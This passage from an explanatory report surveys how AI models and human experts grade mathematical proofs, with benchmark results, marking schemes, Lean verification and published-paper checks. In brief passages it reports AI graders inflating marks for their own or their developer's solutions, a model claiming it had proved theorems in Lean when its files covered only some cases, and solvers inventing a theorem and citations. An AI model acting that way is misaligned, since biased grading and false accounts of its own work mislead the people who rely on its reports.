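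Solution B of the pentagon problem is a harder test, because its answer is correct. The grader would receive the problem, solution A as the reference, the answer 243 and B's three steps. In step 0, B writes that every $n$-gon has $n$ diagonals and concludes that a pentagon has 5. A grader that recomputes only the number finds nothing wrong. A grader that tries the rule on a square finds that it predicts 4 diagonals instead of 2. This makes step 0 an error under two items on the list, a wrong formula and a false assumption. Steps 1 and 2 follow correctly from the 5. The output should look like this:

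`{"first_error_step": 0, "explanation": "The rule that an n-gon has n diagonals is false."}`

(Theron numbers steps from 1, so the same error would be in step 1 there.)

A grader using this prompt could still wrongly return −1. B's rule differs from the reference but gives the same number, so a careless grader could treat it as a valid alternative method. It could also dismiss the false rule as loose wording, since its instructions are to ignore style. Adding a sentence to the prompt about false general claims that happen to hold in the case at hand would fix this.

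Theron tested the prompt on 200 solutions from PROCESSBENCH, the first-error test by Zheng and colleagues. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the first wrong step exactly in 85 of the 100 solutions with an error, and came within one step in 94. It found no error in 97 of the 100 correct solutions. These results give an F1 score of about 0.91 by Zheng and colleagues' formula.

Theron also checked 30 of the study's own solutions by hand, without seeing the grader's verdicts, and agreed with it on exactly which step was wrong in 28. However, all 30 had wrong final answers and the grader was given the correct answer, so it could tell that each solution contained an error and only had to find it. The hand check therefore doesn't show how well the grader would do on a solution like B.

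Of 2,052 solutions with a correct final answer, the grader reported an earlier error in 231, or 11%. These came from problems that the solvers got right only some of the time, and the hand check didn't include any of them. If most of the reports are right, a final-answer check would have passed about 200 faulty solutions. The problems came from GSM8K and the middle levels of MATH, so they were far easier than olympiad proofs.

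### Agreement with expert markers

Olympiad proofs are a better test of whether a model can replace a human marker. ProofAutoGrader's correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 with human experts came from 840 solutions, written by 14 public models for the 60 problems in Luong and colleagues' IMO-ProofBench. On 170 internal versions of one developer's model, the correlation was 0.87. These versions are probably harder to rank, because they are likely to score closer together than 14 models from different companies.

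The most common disagreement was between marks of 0 and 1, which makes little difference to a ranking. But ProofAutoGrader also tended to mark too high. Luong and colleagues used human marks for all their main results on proofs, and they recommend using the grader alongside human checking when the mark on a single solution matters.

IMO-GradingBench is a public set of 1,000 human-marked solutions to the 30 advanced problems, made for testing graders on single solutions. The solutions are split about equally among four categories (correct, almost correct, partial and incorrect), so a grader that always chose the same category would be right about 25% of the time. o3 scored 54.0% on this set in blind grading, where choosing among four categories is harder than choosing between pass and fail.

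### What the reference solution and marking scheme add

Ma and colleagues measured how much each of these materials helps. Their ProofBench has 145 problems from six competitions held between 2022 and 2025, including the IMO and the Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates. o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote a proof for every problem, and the experts marked the resulting 435 proofs from 0 to 7. Six models then graded the proofs with different materials. The table shows the average gap, in points, between the grader's mark and the experts'.

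| Grader | Neither | Reference only | Scheme only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The marking scheme helps every model more than the reference solution does. Providing both helps only o3, and the other five models do slightly worse than with the scheme alone. The instructions may explain part of this, because graders had to follow the scheme exactly when it was the only aid but could treat it as guidance when they also had the reference solution. When Ma and colleagues made the instructions strict for graders given both, Gemini 2.5 Pro's error fell from 1.34 to 1.23 and o4-mini's from 1.37 to 1.27.

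When graders have neither document, their most common error is to give too many marks. o3's marks were 0.92 points too high on average, but this bias almost disappeared when it had both documents. The excess was largest for bad proofs. When o3 graded a proof for a 2022 Putnam problem without either document, it called the proof essentially correct and gave it 7 points. With both documents, it found that a key inequality fails in some cases and gave the same proof 1 point.

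These figures probably overstate the benefit of a marking scheme, because the graders used the same schemes as the experts. When Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a fresh set of schemes from the same prompt, o3's error rose from 0.96 to 1.16, and with schemes by o3 it rose to 1.20. Both errors are still lower than the 1.33 with the reference alone, so a scheme seems to help even if the human markers never saw it. The experts could also look at an AI-written judgement before they settled on a mark, which may have pulled their marks towards those of the models.

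Ma and colleagues' best grader, ProofGrader, runs o3 five times with both documents and takes the median mark. Its marks were within one point of the experts' on 78% of the proofs. Two experts marking the same proof were that close only somewhat more often, 87.5% of the time.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether ProofGrader's marks are good enough for choosing between proofs. o3 wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025, and experts marked all 464. The best proof for each problem, by the experts' marks, averaged 4.62 out of 7, and the proofs ProofGrader picked averaged 4.14. Those picked by a version of o3 that could only answer "correct" or "incorrect" averaged 2.48, partly because it can't rank the proofs it passes. Marks are therefore the better choice for a developer who wants to pick or reward the best of several proofs. Ma and colleagues report that the developers of QED-Nano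 adopted ProofGrader's marking method for training.

### Pass or fail at low cost

For many purposes a pass-or-fail verdict is enough, and cheap models may then do as well as expensive ones. Grayzel tested this in 2026 on 200 solutions from IMO-GradingBench, giving each grader a reference solution and using a pass mark of 6.

| Grader | Agreement with human pass or fail | Cost of 200 gradings |
|---|---|---|
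| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | $0.70 |
| Majority vote of the three cheap models | 85.5% | $1.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default setting | 84.0% | $7.07 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5% | $0.71 |
| Failing every proof | 71.5% | $0 |

Grayzel could rule out that GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the majority vote were more than 5 points worse than the two expensive models. Gemma-4-31B was measurably behind. Gemini scored the same 84.0% with more reasoning, at four times the cost. But more reasoning helped GPT-OSS-120B, whose agreement on another 200 solutions rose from 72% at minimal effort to 84% at the highest.

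The reference solution probably makes this possible by supplying some of what a weak model can't work out itself. In Naik and colleagues' blind grading, cheap models were about 10 points less accurate than the best ones.

The best cheap model depends on the proofs being graded. On the full set of 1,000 solutions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash overtook GPT-OSS-120B (87.3% to 84.2%). When Grayzel compared the three models' kappas on ProofBench, their order reversed completely, with Gemma-4-31B first. A single leaderboard is a poor guide, so anyone planning to rely on one of these models should test it on a sample of their own material.

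The voting rule had a more stable effect. Human markers had passed 341 of the 1,000 solutions. The counts below follow from Grayzel's figures.

| Rule for the three cheap models | Precision | Recall | Correct proofs passed | Wrong proofs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least two must pass the proof | 0.744 | 0.912 | 311 | 107 |
| All three must pass the proof | 0.855 | 0.777 | 265 | 45 |

Requiring all three to agree removes more than half of the false passes, but also 46 correct proofs. Grayzel noticed this strict rule only during the analysis, then predicted that it would have the highest agreement on 600 solutions not used in that analysis. Instead, several rules tied at about 87%. The strict rule again had higher precision than the majority vote, 0.861 compared with 0.776, and did so on ProofBench too. A developer building a training set, where false passes do the most damage, might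 prefer the strict rule, while a teacher who wants to avoid failing good work might prefer the majority vote.

Even under the strict rule, about one pass in seven is wrong. Most of these errors are small. Human markers had given 32 of the 45 wrongly passed proofs a 4 or 5, but Grayzel limited the graders to 0, 1, 6 and 7. For a proof worth a 5, a grader had to choose between 1 and 6, and a 6 is a pass. The other 13 proofs, about 4% of all passes, got a 3 or lower from the human markers.

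Some of the disagreements may also be matters of judgement. Grayzel had GPT-5.5 grade 40 of the disputed proofs without showing it any earlier marks. Its marks agreed with the human's on 22 and with the three cheap models' on 18. Its decisions often depended on questions that human markers could also disagree about, such as whether a solver may cite a classical theorem without proving it.

### Checking published papers

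A research paper has no reference solution or marking scheme, yet mathematicians began using models to check published papers in 2026. They usually ask the model for specific errors instead of a mark. Alonso Castillo-Ramirez, a mathematician at the University of Guadalajara, argues in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (2026) that a person can check a specific error quickly. If a model reports that a lemma fails for $n = 2$ and shows why, a mathematician can confirm the error in minutes, whereas certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks.

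Castillo-Ramirez had AI check a few dozen papers, and it reported a mistake in five. Castillo-Ramirez checked the five reports and found them all correct. Some gave counterexamples to published theorems. One was about a 2023 paper by Castillo-Ramirez, where ChatGPT 5.6 Sol found a faulty step in the proof of a theorem that still seems to be true. A co-author had independently noticed the same fault months earlier.

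Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, describes a much larger search in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). Gehrunger and colleagues at MathArena had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems of papers on the arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, and look for counterexamples. Each counterexample was then checked and rated for severity, though Gehrunger doesn't say whether people or models did this. Of 656 papers from January 2025 to July 2026, about 6% had a major error, meaning a central claim needed reworking. Another 30% had an error that was easy to fix.

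Only two of the 137 papers from August and September 2026 (1.5%) had a major error, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Gehrunger thinks some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found. Gehrunger also mentions that more of the recent papers may be partly AI-written, and that models may be worse at spotting errors in such arguments.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, a checking system that runs on frontier models, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, all of which had been through the company's internal review. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the preprints' main conclusions still held after revision. In *KAPPA* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 found the known error in each of three published statistics papers. It was less reliable about its own work, and for one paper reported that it had proved two theorems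 in Lean when its files covered only some of the cases.

These results are good evidence that a model's report of an error deserves attention, but much weaker evidence about papers in which a model finds nothing, because nobody counted the errors that the models missed. Castillo-Ramirez says this directly. The MathArena search would also miss a faulty proof of a true theorem, like the one in Castillo-Ramirez's paper, because a counterexample can only expose a false theorem.

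Such misses happened in one of the OSVerify cases. GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof of a 2022 conjecture, and OpenAI's Codex reviewed it. OSVerify then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof.

To measure how often this happens, researchers need papers with known errors. They can insert errors themselves, but *K2-Horizon* (2026) warns that these can differ from the mistakes mathematicians make. Its developers are building MathErrataBench, a benchmark of how well models find problems in research papers. They note that models often confuse serious errors with harmless typos, since either may involve only a couple of symbols.

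## The case for confirming a model's pass by other means

A grader's accuracy is an average over many verdicts, but a mathematician usually needs to know whether a particular proof is right. Suppose 95% of a grader's passes are correct, and a researcher builds on ten results that the grader passed. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten results are correct is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, and the researcher can't tell from the grader's record which results might be wrong.

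A single missed case can void a proof. The first problem of the 2024 Putnam asks for which positive integers $n$ there are positive integers $a$, $b$ and $c$ with $2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n$. The answer is only $n = 1$, where $(1, 2, 2)$ works. To rule out larger $n$, a solver can assume that $a$, $b$ and $c$ have no common factor, since dividing one out gives another solution. The solver then argues:

1. $2a^n$ and $4c^n$ are even, so $3b^n$ is even, and therefore $b$ is even.
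2. Now $3b^n$ and $4c^n$ are multiples of 4, so $2a^n$ is too, and $a$ is even.
3. Now $2a^n$ and $3b^n$ are multiples of 8, so $4c^n$ is too, and $c$ is even.

All three numbers are even, which contradicts the assumption. But step 3 fails for $n = 2$. If $b = 2$, for example, $3b^2$ is 12, which is not a multiple of 8. OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a 2025 model, used this argument for every $n \ge 2$, so it never proved the case $n = 2$, which needs a separate proof. In a test by the blog Lemmata, the same model graded the solution in four fresh chats and gave it full marks each time. DeepSeek-R1 found the gap in two of its four attempts.

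Some people would have an expert confirm a model's pass, because an expert knows which step of a proof is the hard one and reads it most closely. Others would use a formal proof checker, so that nobody has to judge whether a step is convincing. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives the definition of proof behind this second approach, which goes back to the mathematician David Hilbert. A proof is a list of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier statements, $A$ and "$A$ implies the new statement". A program can check such a list mechanically. But Nesterov knows of no mathematician who has submitted an article written strictly this way, so someone has to translate the proof into this form first.

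### How experts mark

Before ProofRank, Petrov worked on *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), which had experts mark AI solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). Each of the four markers had been on a national IMO team or reached the last stage of selection for one. They practised on three problems from the previous year. Two of them then independently marked each problem from 0 to 7, and the published scores are averages of their marks. The USAMO publishes no marking schemes, so the researchers wrote their own, based on forum solutions that the markers had checked. Markers could give points for approaches that the scheme didn't cover, and they recorded a reason for any partial credit.

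Having two people mark every solution is expensive on a large scale. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) collects verdicts on 5,062 AI proofs of 1,010 competition problems, and a second expert graded only about 10% of the proofs. Thirteen experts did the grading in four weeks, marking each proof correct or incorrect with a written justification. The guidelines set a limit on how many omissions a correct proof could have. Four experienced judges first tried the guidelines on about 300 proofs, grading around 35% of them twice, and the team rewrote the unclear parts. Judges could abstain, or flag a verdict as uncertain, which they did for fewer than 3% of proofs.

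A coordinator reviewed the disagreements to see whether a judge had misunderstood something, the instructions were ambiguous, or someone had overlooked an error. Most came from overlooked errors, which clearer instructions can't prevent.

The two judges agreed on 90.4% of the proofs that both graded. Dekoninck and colleagues use this to estimate how often a single judge is wrong. Two judges agree if both are right or both are wrong, so if each errs with probability $p$, independently of the other:

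$$0.904 = (1-p)^2 + p^2$$

This gives $p \approx 5\%$. The true figure could be higher, because some errors are hard for everyone to see, and two judges who miss the same error count as agreeing.

### Models and experts on the same solutions

Petrov and colleagues also had three models mark the USAMO solutions. Each model received the marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of a marked answer. The table gives total scores out of 42 for four of the eleven solvers.

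| Solver | Experts | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 18.4 | 15.2 | 12.0 |
| Claude 3.7 | 1.5 | 19.0 | 18.4 | 2.0 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 19.3 | 21.0 | 12.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 19.5 | 17.1 | 11.1 |

o3-mini and Claude 3.7 often gave points for wrong or unjustified reasoning. o3-mini gave its own solutions about 22 times as many points as the experts did. o4-mini was much closer to the experts overall, but it favoured solutions by OpenAI models. Across all eleven solvers, its totals were about 8.5 points too high for OpenAI's models and 2.8 points too high for the others.

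These results are now mainly of historical interest. Later in 2025, Dekoninck and colleagues tested newer models on 292 proofs from their corpus, of which 36% were correct. They evaluated each grader with a single run, then with a majority vote of five runs.

| Grader | One run | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.3% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | 88.1% |
| o3 | 83.1% | 84.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6% | 75.0% |
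| GPT-4.1 | 61.4% | 60.8% |

GPT-5 agreed with the human verdicts about as often as two experts agree with each other. GPT-4.1 did slightly worse than a grader that fails every proof, which would score 64%. Dekoninck and colleagues say their results look so much better than those of *Proof or Bluff?* because they used newer models, more problems, clearer prompts and pass-or-fail verdicts, which are easier to get right than marks. By the 2026 IMO, NVIDIA's graders gave marks that were only about 2 points out of 42 too high.

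GPT-5 still disagreed with the human verdict on about 31 of the 292 proofs, and some of those human verdicts are probably wrong. If experts err 5% of the time and GPT-5's mistakes are independent of theirs, GPT-5 would be wrong on about 6% of proofs. That is close to the experts' assumed rate, but this estimate also depends on the independence assumption.

The corpus has some evidence that a model is not an independent checker of its own work. Of the four models that served as both solver and grader, three were least accurate when grading their own proofs. o3 correctly graded 76.9% of its own proofs and 85% to 88% of those by the other three. Anyone confirming a pass should therefore at least avoid using the model that wrote the solution.

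### How mathematicians graded First Proof

Olympiad markers can consult known solutions. First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, instead tests AI on problems that its contributors have solved without publishing the solutions. *First Proof* (2026), which introduced the first ten problems in February, left open how to grade the answers. People discussed the answers online, without formal verdicts. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* describes how the company used ChatGPT to help verify its entries and had people choose the best of several attempts on some problems. The company acknowledges that this was not a properly controlled evaluation.

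The organisers graded the second batch formally. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how they ran four AI systems on ten new problems and got 39 solutions. Thirty specialists refereed the solutions, most of them at a two-day meeting at Harvard in June. The organisers used code names to hide which system had written each solution, and gave every solution two or three referees. Referees could discuss the mathematics with each other but had to reach their own judgements. An editorial board then combined their reports into one verdict on each solution. Nature reported that no earlier test had combined research-level problems, answers absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

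The referees rated each solution as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected. The organisers suggested counting a gap as minor if the referee was so sure a competent specialist could fix it that nobody would need to check the fix. Bad writing or missing citations alone could not lower a correct solution's rating below minor revisions. Of the 39 solutions, 5 were essentially flawless, 12 needed minor revisions, 3 needed major revisions and 19 were rejected.

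Many of the failed solutions looked like finished papers. The referees noticed that solvers often wrote out routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest one. Their reports include these errors:

- **An invented theorem.** ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem from an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem, and deduced the result from it. The paper contains no such theorem, and the invented one was essentially the statement to be proved.
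- **A false lemma.** The UCLA system based a probability proof on a comparison lemma that it attributed to the literature. The referees constructed a counterexample.
- **"Everywhere" for "almost everywhere".** ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem as though it held at every point, when it allows exceptions on a set of measure zero. The whole difficulty of the problem lay in those exceptions. The editors thought a non-specialist would struggle to find this error.
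- **A made-up definition.** Princeton's system worked from a wrong definition of the property it had to prove, citing a paper older than the definition for that setting.
- **A citation that doesn't support the claim.** ProofCouncil, a system from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, cited two sources for a key fact. One covers only a special case and the other is irrelevant. The referees think the fact is probably true but needs substantial work to prove.

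Some errors could be found without specialist knowledge. In another proof by Princeton's system, a referee multiplied all the lengths by $c$ and noticed that one side of an inequality grew as $c^4$ and the other as $c^5$, so the inequality had to fail for some $c$. A language model could do this check too, but checking the invented theorem requires access to Guth's paper.

The problem authors had reported similar faults in the first batch. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) sorts these into invented citations, false premises presented as background knowledge, easier problems solved in place of the original, and local steps that the solver never showed to fit together. In one case a model called a false claim "a fundamental result" and reasoned correctly from it to the wrong answer. A grader that checks only whether each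 step follows from the one before would find little wrong with that solution.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) has since used 16 proofs from the second batch, 13 flawed and 3 correct, to test graders. Graders first check that the proof addresses the assigned problem, which matters because one solver there proved a weaker theorem instead. Three correct proofs are too few to measure precisely how often graders fail a correct proof.

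For the third batch, in October 2026, thirty experts scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct at 0.5 or above. A blank answer got zero. First Proof (2026) introduced the negative scores to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that negative scores also account for the burden of reading an incorrect proof.

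ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one of the models ProofCouncil calls, solved seven on its own. Anthropic's system, Siege, submitted only five solutions, and three were correct. Humanize, built on the open-weight model Kimi K3, made major errors in every solution. The best systems had improved a great deal since June, but a reader still couldn't accept a GPT-6 Astra proof just because it looked complete.

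### What a formal proof checker confirms

Using Lean takes two translations. Someone, or a model, first writes the problem as a formal statement, and then writes the proof as steps that Lean can check. The Putnam problem's claim for $n \ge 2$ could look like this:

```lean
theorem putnam (n a b c : ℕ) (hn : 2 ≤ n)
    (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) (hc : 0 < c) :
    2 * a^n + 3 * b^n ≠ 4 * c^n
```

The first two lines introduce the four numbers and their conditions, and the last line is the claim. If a translator copied o3-mini-high's argument into Lean, the checker would stop at step 3, because the argument gives no reason why $4c^n$ is a multiple of 8 when $n = 2$.

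But if the translator had written `3 ≤ n`, the same argument would work, and Lean would correctly certify a theorem that leaves out $n = 2$. Leaving out the three conditions that $a$, $b$ and $c$ are positive would make the statement false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and the two sides are equal when $a = b = c = 0$. That mistake is easier to catch, since nobody could complete the proof.

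Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement is the one people meant. A reviewer also needs to check which axioms the proof uses, because Lean lets an author mark a missing proof with the word `sorry` and continue. The reviewer also has to read the definitions, because changing one can change what a theorem means without changing its text.

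In *ProofPatch*, Che, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a tool to help with this review and measured how well a model judges whether a formal statement matches the original. They used 1,527 formal statements, mostly model translations of textbook exercises, which people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. The grader, the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B, was right 84.5% of the time and caught 87% of the unfaithful statements. About 60% of the statements were unfaithful, so a grader that rejected everything would have been right around 60% of the time.

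The model did much worse on graduate-level mathematics. It flagged 78 of 143 statements as unfaithful, but only 40 of those 78 were. Stronger models may do better, but Che and colleagues tested only this one.

ProofPatch also uses Lean to look for faults. It searches for counterexamples, checks whether the conditions contradict each other, and removes conditions one at a time to see whether the proof needs them. When Che and colleagues counted only counterexamples and contradictions, the tool flagged 47 statements, and 45 of those flags matched the human label. But these two checks found only about 5% of the unfaithful statements, rising to 8% when unneeded conditions also counted. Most of the rest were true and consistent but didn't match the original problem, like the Putnam theorem with `3 ≤ n`, so only a comparison with that problem can expose them.

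A translation that Lean accepts may still not be faithful to the original statement, so acceptance is a poor sign of faithfulness. Che and colleagues cite a test in which an agent built on GPT-5.2 translated 227 graduate-level statements into Lean. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations, but only 57.7% were faithful.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem, in November 2026. Both proofs came with formal versions in Lean. When a proof has a formal version, human readers can concentrate on the statement and its definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof.

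A mathematician still has to confirm that each formal statement matches its open problem, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted when OpenAI released ten results in August 2026. OpenAI's October release covered 372 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 42% came with a complete Lean proof, and that four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the originals. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

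### Cost, coverage and human error

The most obvious objection to expert confirmation is that it takes so much time and effort. Lauren Williams, one of First Proof's organisers, calls grading AI solutions "kind of a painful, thankless task" in Howlett (2026), *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*. If all 30 referees worked for both days of the Harvard meeting, they spent about a day and a half of expert time on each solution. Even that was fast, as Howlett reports that reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more.

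A developer can limit the cost of expert review by sending experts only the solutions that a model passes, and only when a mistake would matter. If the model rejects most of the wrong solutions, experts have far fewer to read. However, nobody reviews the correct solutions that the model rejected.

Formal checking can't yet cover every solution. Dekoninck and colleagues found in 2025 that the best model built to write formal proofs solved under 19% of PutnamBench, a set of undergraduate competition problems, while Gemini 2.5 Pro solved almost 83% of a subset in ordinary language. OpenAI's October release shows that formal proving has improved a lot since then, although more than half of the 372 results still lacked a complete Lean proof. Open problems remain hard to settle this way. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AIs 68 problems that were open in August 2026 and accepted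 only Lean proofs or disproofs. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others solved none. These scores depend on both finding a proof and formalising it, so they don't show how many correct proofs models would fail to formalise.

A failed translation is also weak evidence about the original proof. Petrov and colleagues point out that a formal checker can reject mostly correct reasoning because of a small slip. A teacher would usually give such a solution most of the marks.

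Experts make mistakes too, and they can disagree about the standard as well as the mathematics. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) includes two marking policies that treat the same gap differently. Omitting a difficult argument is a substantial error under the olympiad policy, but it can count as minor under the policy for First Proof problems if the solver states the claim and gives a coherent route to it. In the second batch, referees debated whether to reject ProofCouncil's solution with the unsupported citation or ask for major revisions. *RMA* (2026) assigns at least three experts to each first-batch problem and reports a solution as correct only if all of them agree, and as inconclusive if they split.

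Confirmation is most useful when the second check has different weaknesses from the first. Suppose a grader passes 10% of wrong proofs and an expert misses the error in 5% of them. If their misses are independent, both will pass only 0.5% of wrong proofs. If the expert misses only errors that the grader also misses, both will pass 5%. Formal tools can help by finding errors that people overlook. ProofPatch disagreed with the human labels on two statements. People had labelled both faithful, but both are false at $n = 0$.

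## How often a correct answer comes from faulty working

The published share of correct answers that come from faulty working ranges from under 4% to 100%, depending on the problems, the solver and how strictly the reader judges the working. People who read the working expect a higher share than people who compare only answers.

### How wrong steps reach a right answer

Sometimes two mistakes cancel. A solver working out 7 − (2 − 5) might wrongly expand it to 7 − 2 − 5, then add the 5 instead of subtracting it and get 10, the correct answer.

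In *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang and colleagues describe six other ways faulty working can lead to a correct answer. They found these in solutions with correct answers from a small Qwen3 model that they had trained by rewarding correct answers.

| Fault | Example | Times found |
|---|---|---|
| Using a rule without checking its conditions | Dividing by $x$ without ruling out $x = 0$, when $x$ turns out to be 2 | 34 |
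| A false method that fits the case | Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| A pattern guessed from small cases | $n^2+n$ is even for $n = 1, 2, 3$, so it is always even | 21 |
| A "miracle step" | Writing $x = 1003$ after confused working, with no reason given | 21 |
| An unproved claim that is true | Assuming that the triangle with the largest area is equilateral | 18 |
| A mistake that doesn't affect the answer | Finding $x = -5$ instead of 5, when the question asks for $\lvert x \rvert$ | 15 |

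Many of these shortcuts fail on similar problems. Cancelling the 6s in 36/64 gives 3/4, but the correct answer is 9/16. The formula $n^2+n+41$ gives a prime for every $n$ from 0 to 39, but for $n = 40$ it gives $41^2$.

Miracle steps are harder to explain. In one example, the solver had to find every pair of functions $f$ and $g$ that satisfies a complicated equation. It tried two pairs that failed, then proposed $f(n) = n$ and $g(n) = 1$ without saying where they came from. It checked this pair only at $n = 1$ and declared it the only solution, which is correct.

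Mang and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised some answers. When they made it answer without any working, its 64 most likely answers included the right one for 83% of the problems on which it had taken a miracle step, compared with 63% of the problems with other faults. For all problems, the figure ranged from 33% to 73% across the four benchmarks they used. On one of these, the 2024 AIME, 64 blind guesses would include the right answer only 6.4% of the time. Memory isn't the only possible explanation, because the model may also have used the problem to narrow the range of answers.

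### What PROCESSBENCH measured

When Zheng and colleagues built PROCESSBENCH in December 2024, they measured how the share of correct answers with faulty working changes with problem difficulty. Twelve open Qwen and Llama models wrote its 3,400 solutions. Three experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics looked for the first error in each solution, using a reference solution, and up to two more joined until three agreed. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions, nearly all because no three experts agreed.

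The experts looked for four kinds of error. A mathematical error is a wrong calculation, faulty algebra or a misused formula. A logical error is an invalid deduction or an unwarranted assumption. A conceptual error is a misunderstanding of the problem or a mathematical idea. A completeness error is a missing condition or justification.

One problem was to find $n$ between 0 and 180 with $\cos n^\circ = \cos 568^\circ$. Step 1 of the solution correctly reduced 568° to 208°. Step 2 used the false identity $\cos\theta = \cos(180^\circ - \theta)$, so the experts gave the solution the label 2. One grader, QwQ-32B-Preview, caught the error by testing the identity with 30°.

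The table shows how many solutions with a correct final answer had a faulty step, and how well two models of the time found the first error in a solution. The models' scores use Zheng and colleagues' version of F1, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Problem set | Right answers checked | With a faulty step | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 200 | 7 (3.5%) | 79.2 | 93.2 |
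| MATH (high-school competitions) | 500 | 94 (18.8%) | 63.6 | 88.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 (32.2%) | 51.4 | 87.2 |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | 500 | 259 (51.8%) | 53.5 | 82.4 |

The solvers were weak by 2026 standards, and some of the faults were missing justifications rather than false steps. However, the discarded solutions may have been worse than the rest, since on Omni-MATH the first three experts agreed on only 48% of the flawed solutions, compared with 80% of the fully correct ones.

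Newer models don't score much better on this test. In *LSR-Ben* (2026), with extended reasoning, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 84.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 81.0 and GPT-5.5 80.1, all below o1-mini's 2024 average of 87.9. Part of the difference comes from the set-up, since Llama-3.3-70B scored 58.0 in the original study and 52.6 in *LSR-Ben*. Newer graders may also score lower because they object to steps that the experts accepted. On LSR-Ben's own science and logic problems, GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning put the first error too early in 42% of the flawed solutions and missed it in 18%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 91 in Theron's test, but it was given the reference solution and the correct answer.

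### Finding errors in stronger solvers' work

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test built from 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent olympiad-level problems. Most are open-ended, so a grader can't rely on having seen the answer before. Experts spent over 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps. They were stricter than PROCESSBENCH's experts, and also marked as wrong any step that depended on an earlier mistake.

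GPT-5 scored 69.7 at finding the first error, Gemini 2.5 Pro 52.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 39.3. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model trained to score steps, fell from 78.3 on PROCESSBENCH to 37.3, and Llama-3.3-70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5. The weakest graders marked almost every step as correct.

Smaller step-scoring models had already done poorly on hard problems in PROCESSBENCH. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (Pala, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model, trained to detect mathematical errors separately from contradictions with the problem or earlier steps. It scored 77.9 on GSM8K but 59.7 on Omni-MATH.

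Results from 2026 show little progress on Hard2Verify. GPT-5 scored 85.8 when it had to label every step right or wrong, and *Reasoning Jury* (2026) reports 85.3 for the newer GPT-5.4 with the same prompt. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), which uses more advanced proofs, GPT-5.5 accepted 78.9% of the valid proofs and rejected 73.3% of the invalid ones. The rejection rate fell to 55.1% when a rejection counted only if GPT-5.5's explanation and the location of the error also matched the experts', which means about a quarter of its correct rejections were for the wrong reason.

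Any count of faulty solutions that relies on a model is therefore rough, and on hard problems a human count is safer.

### Whether the gap narrows

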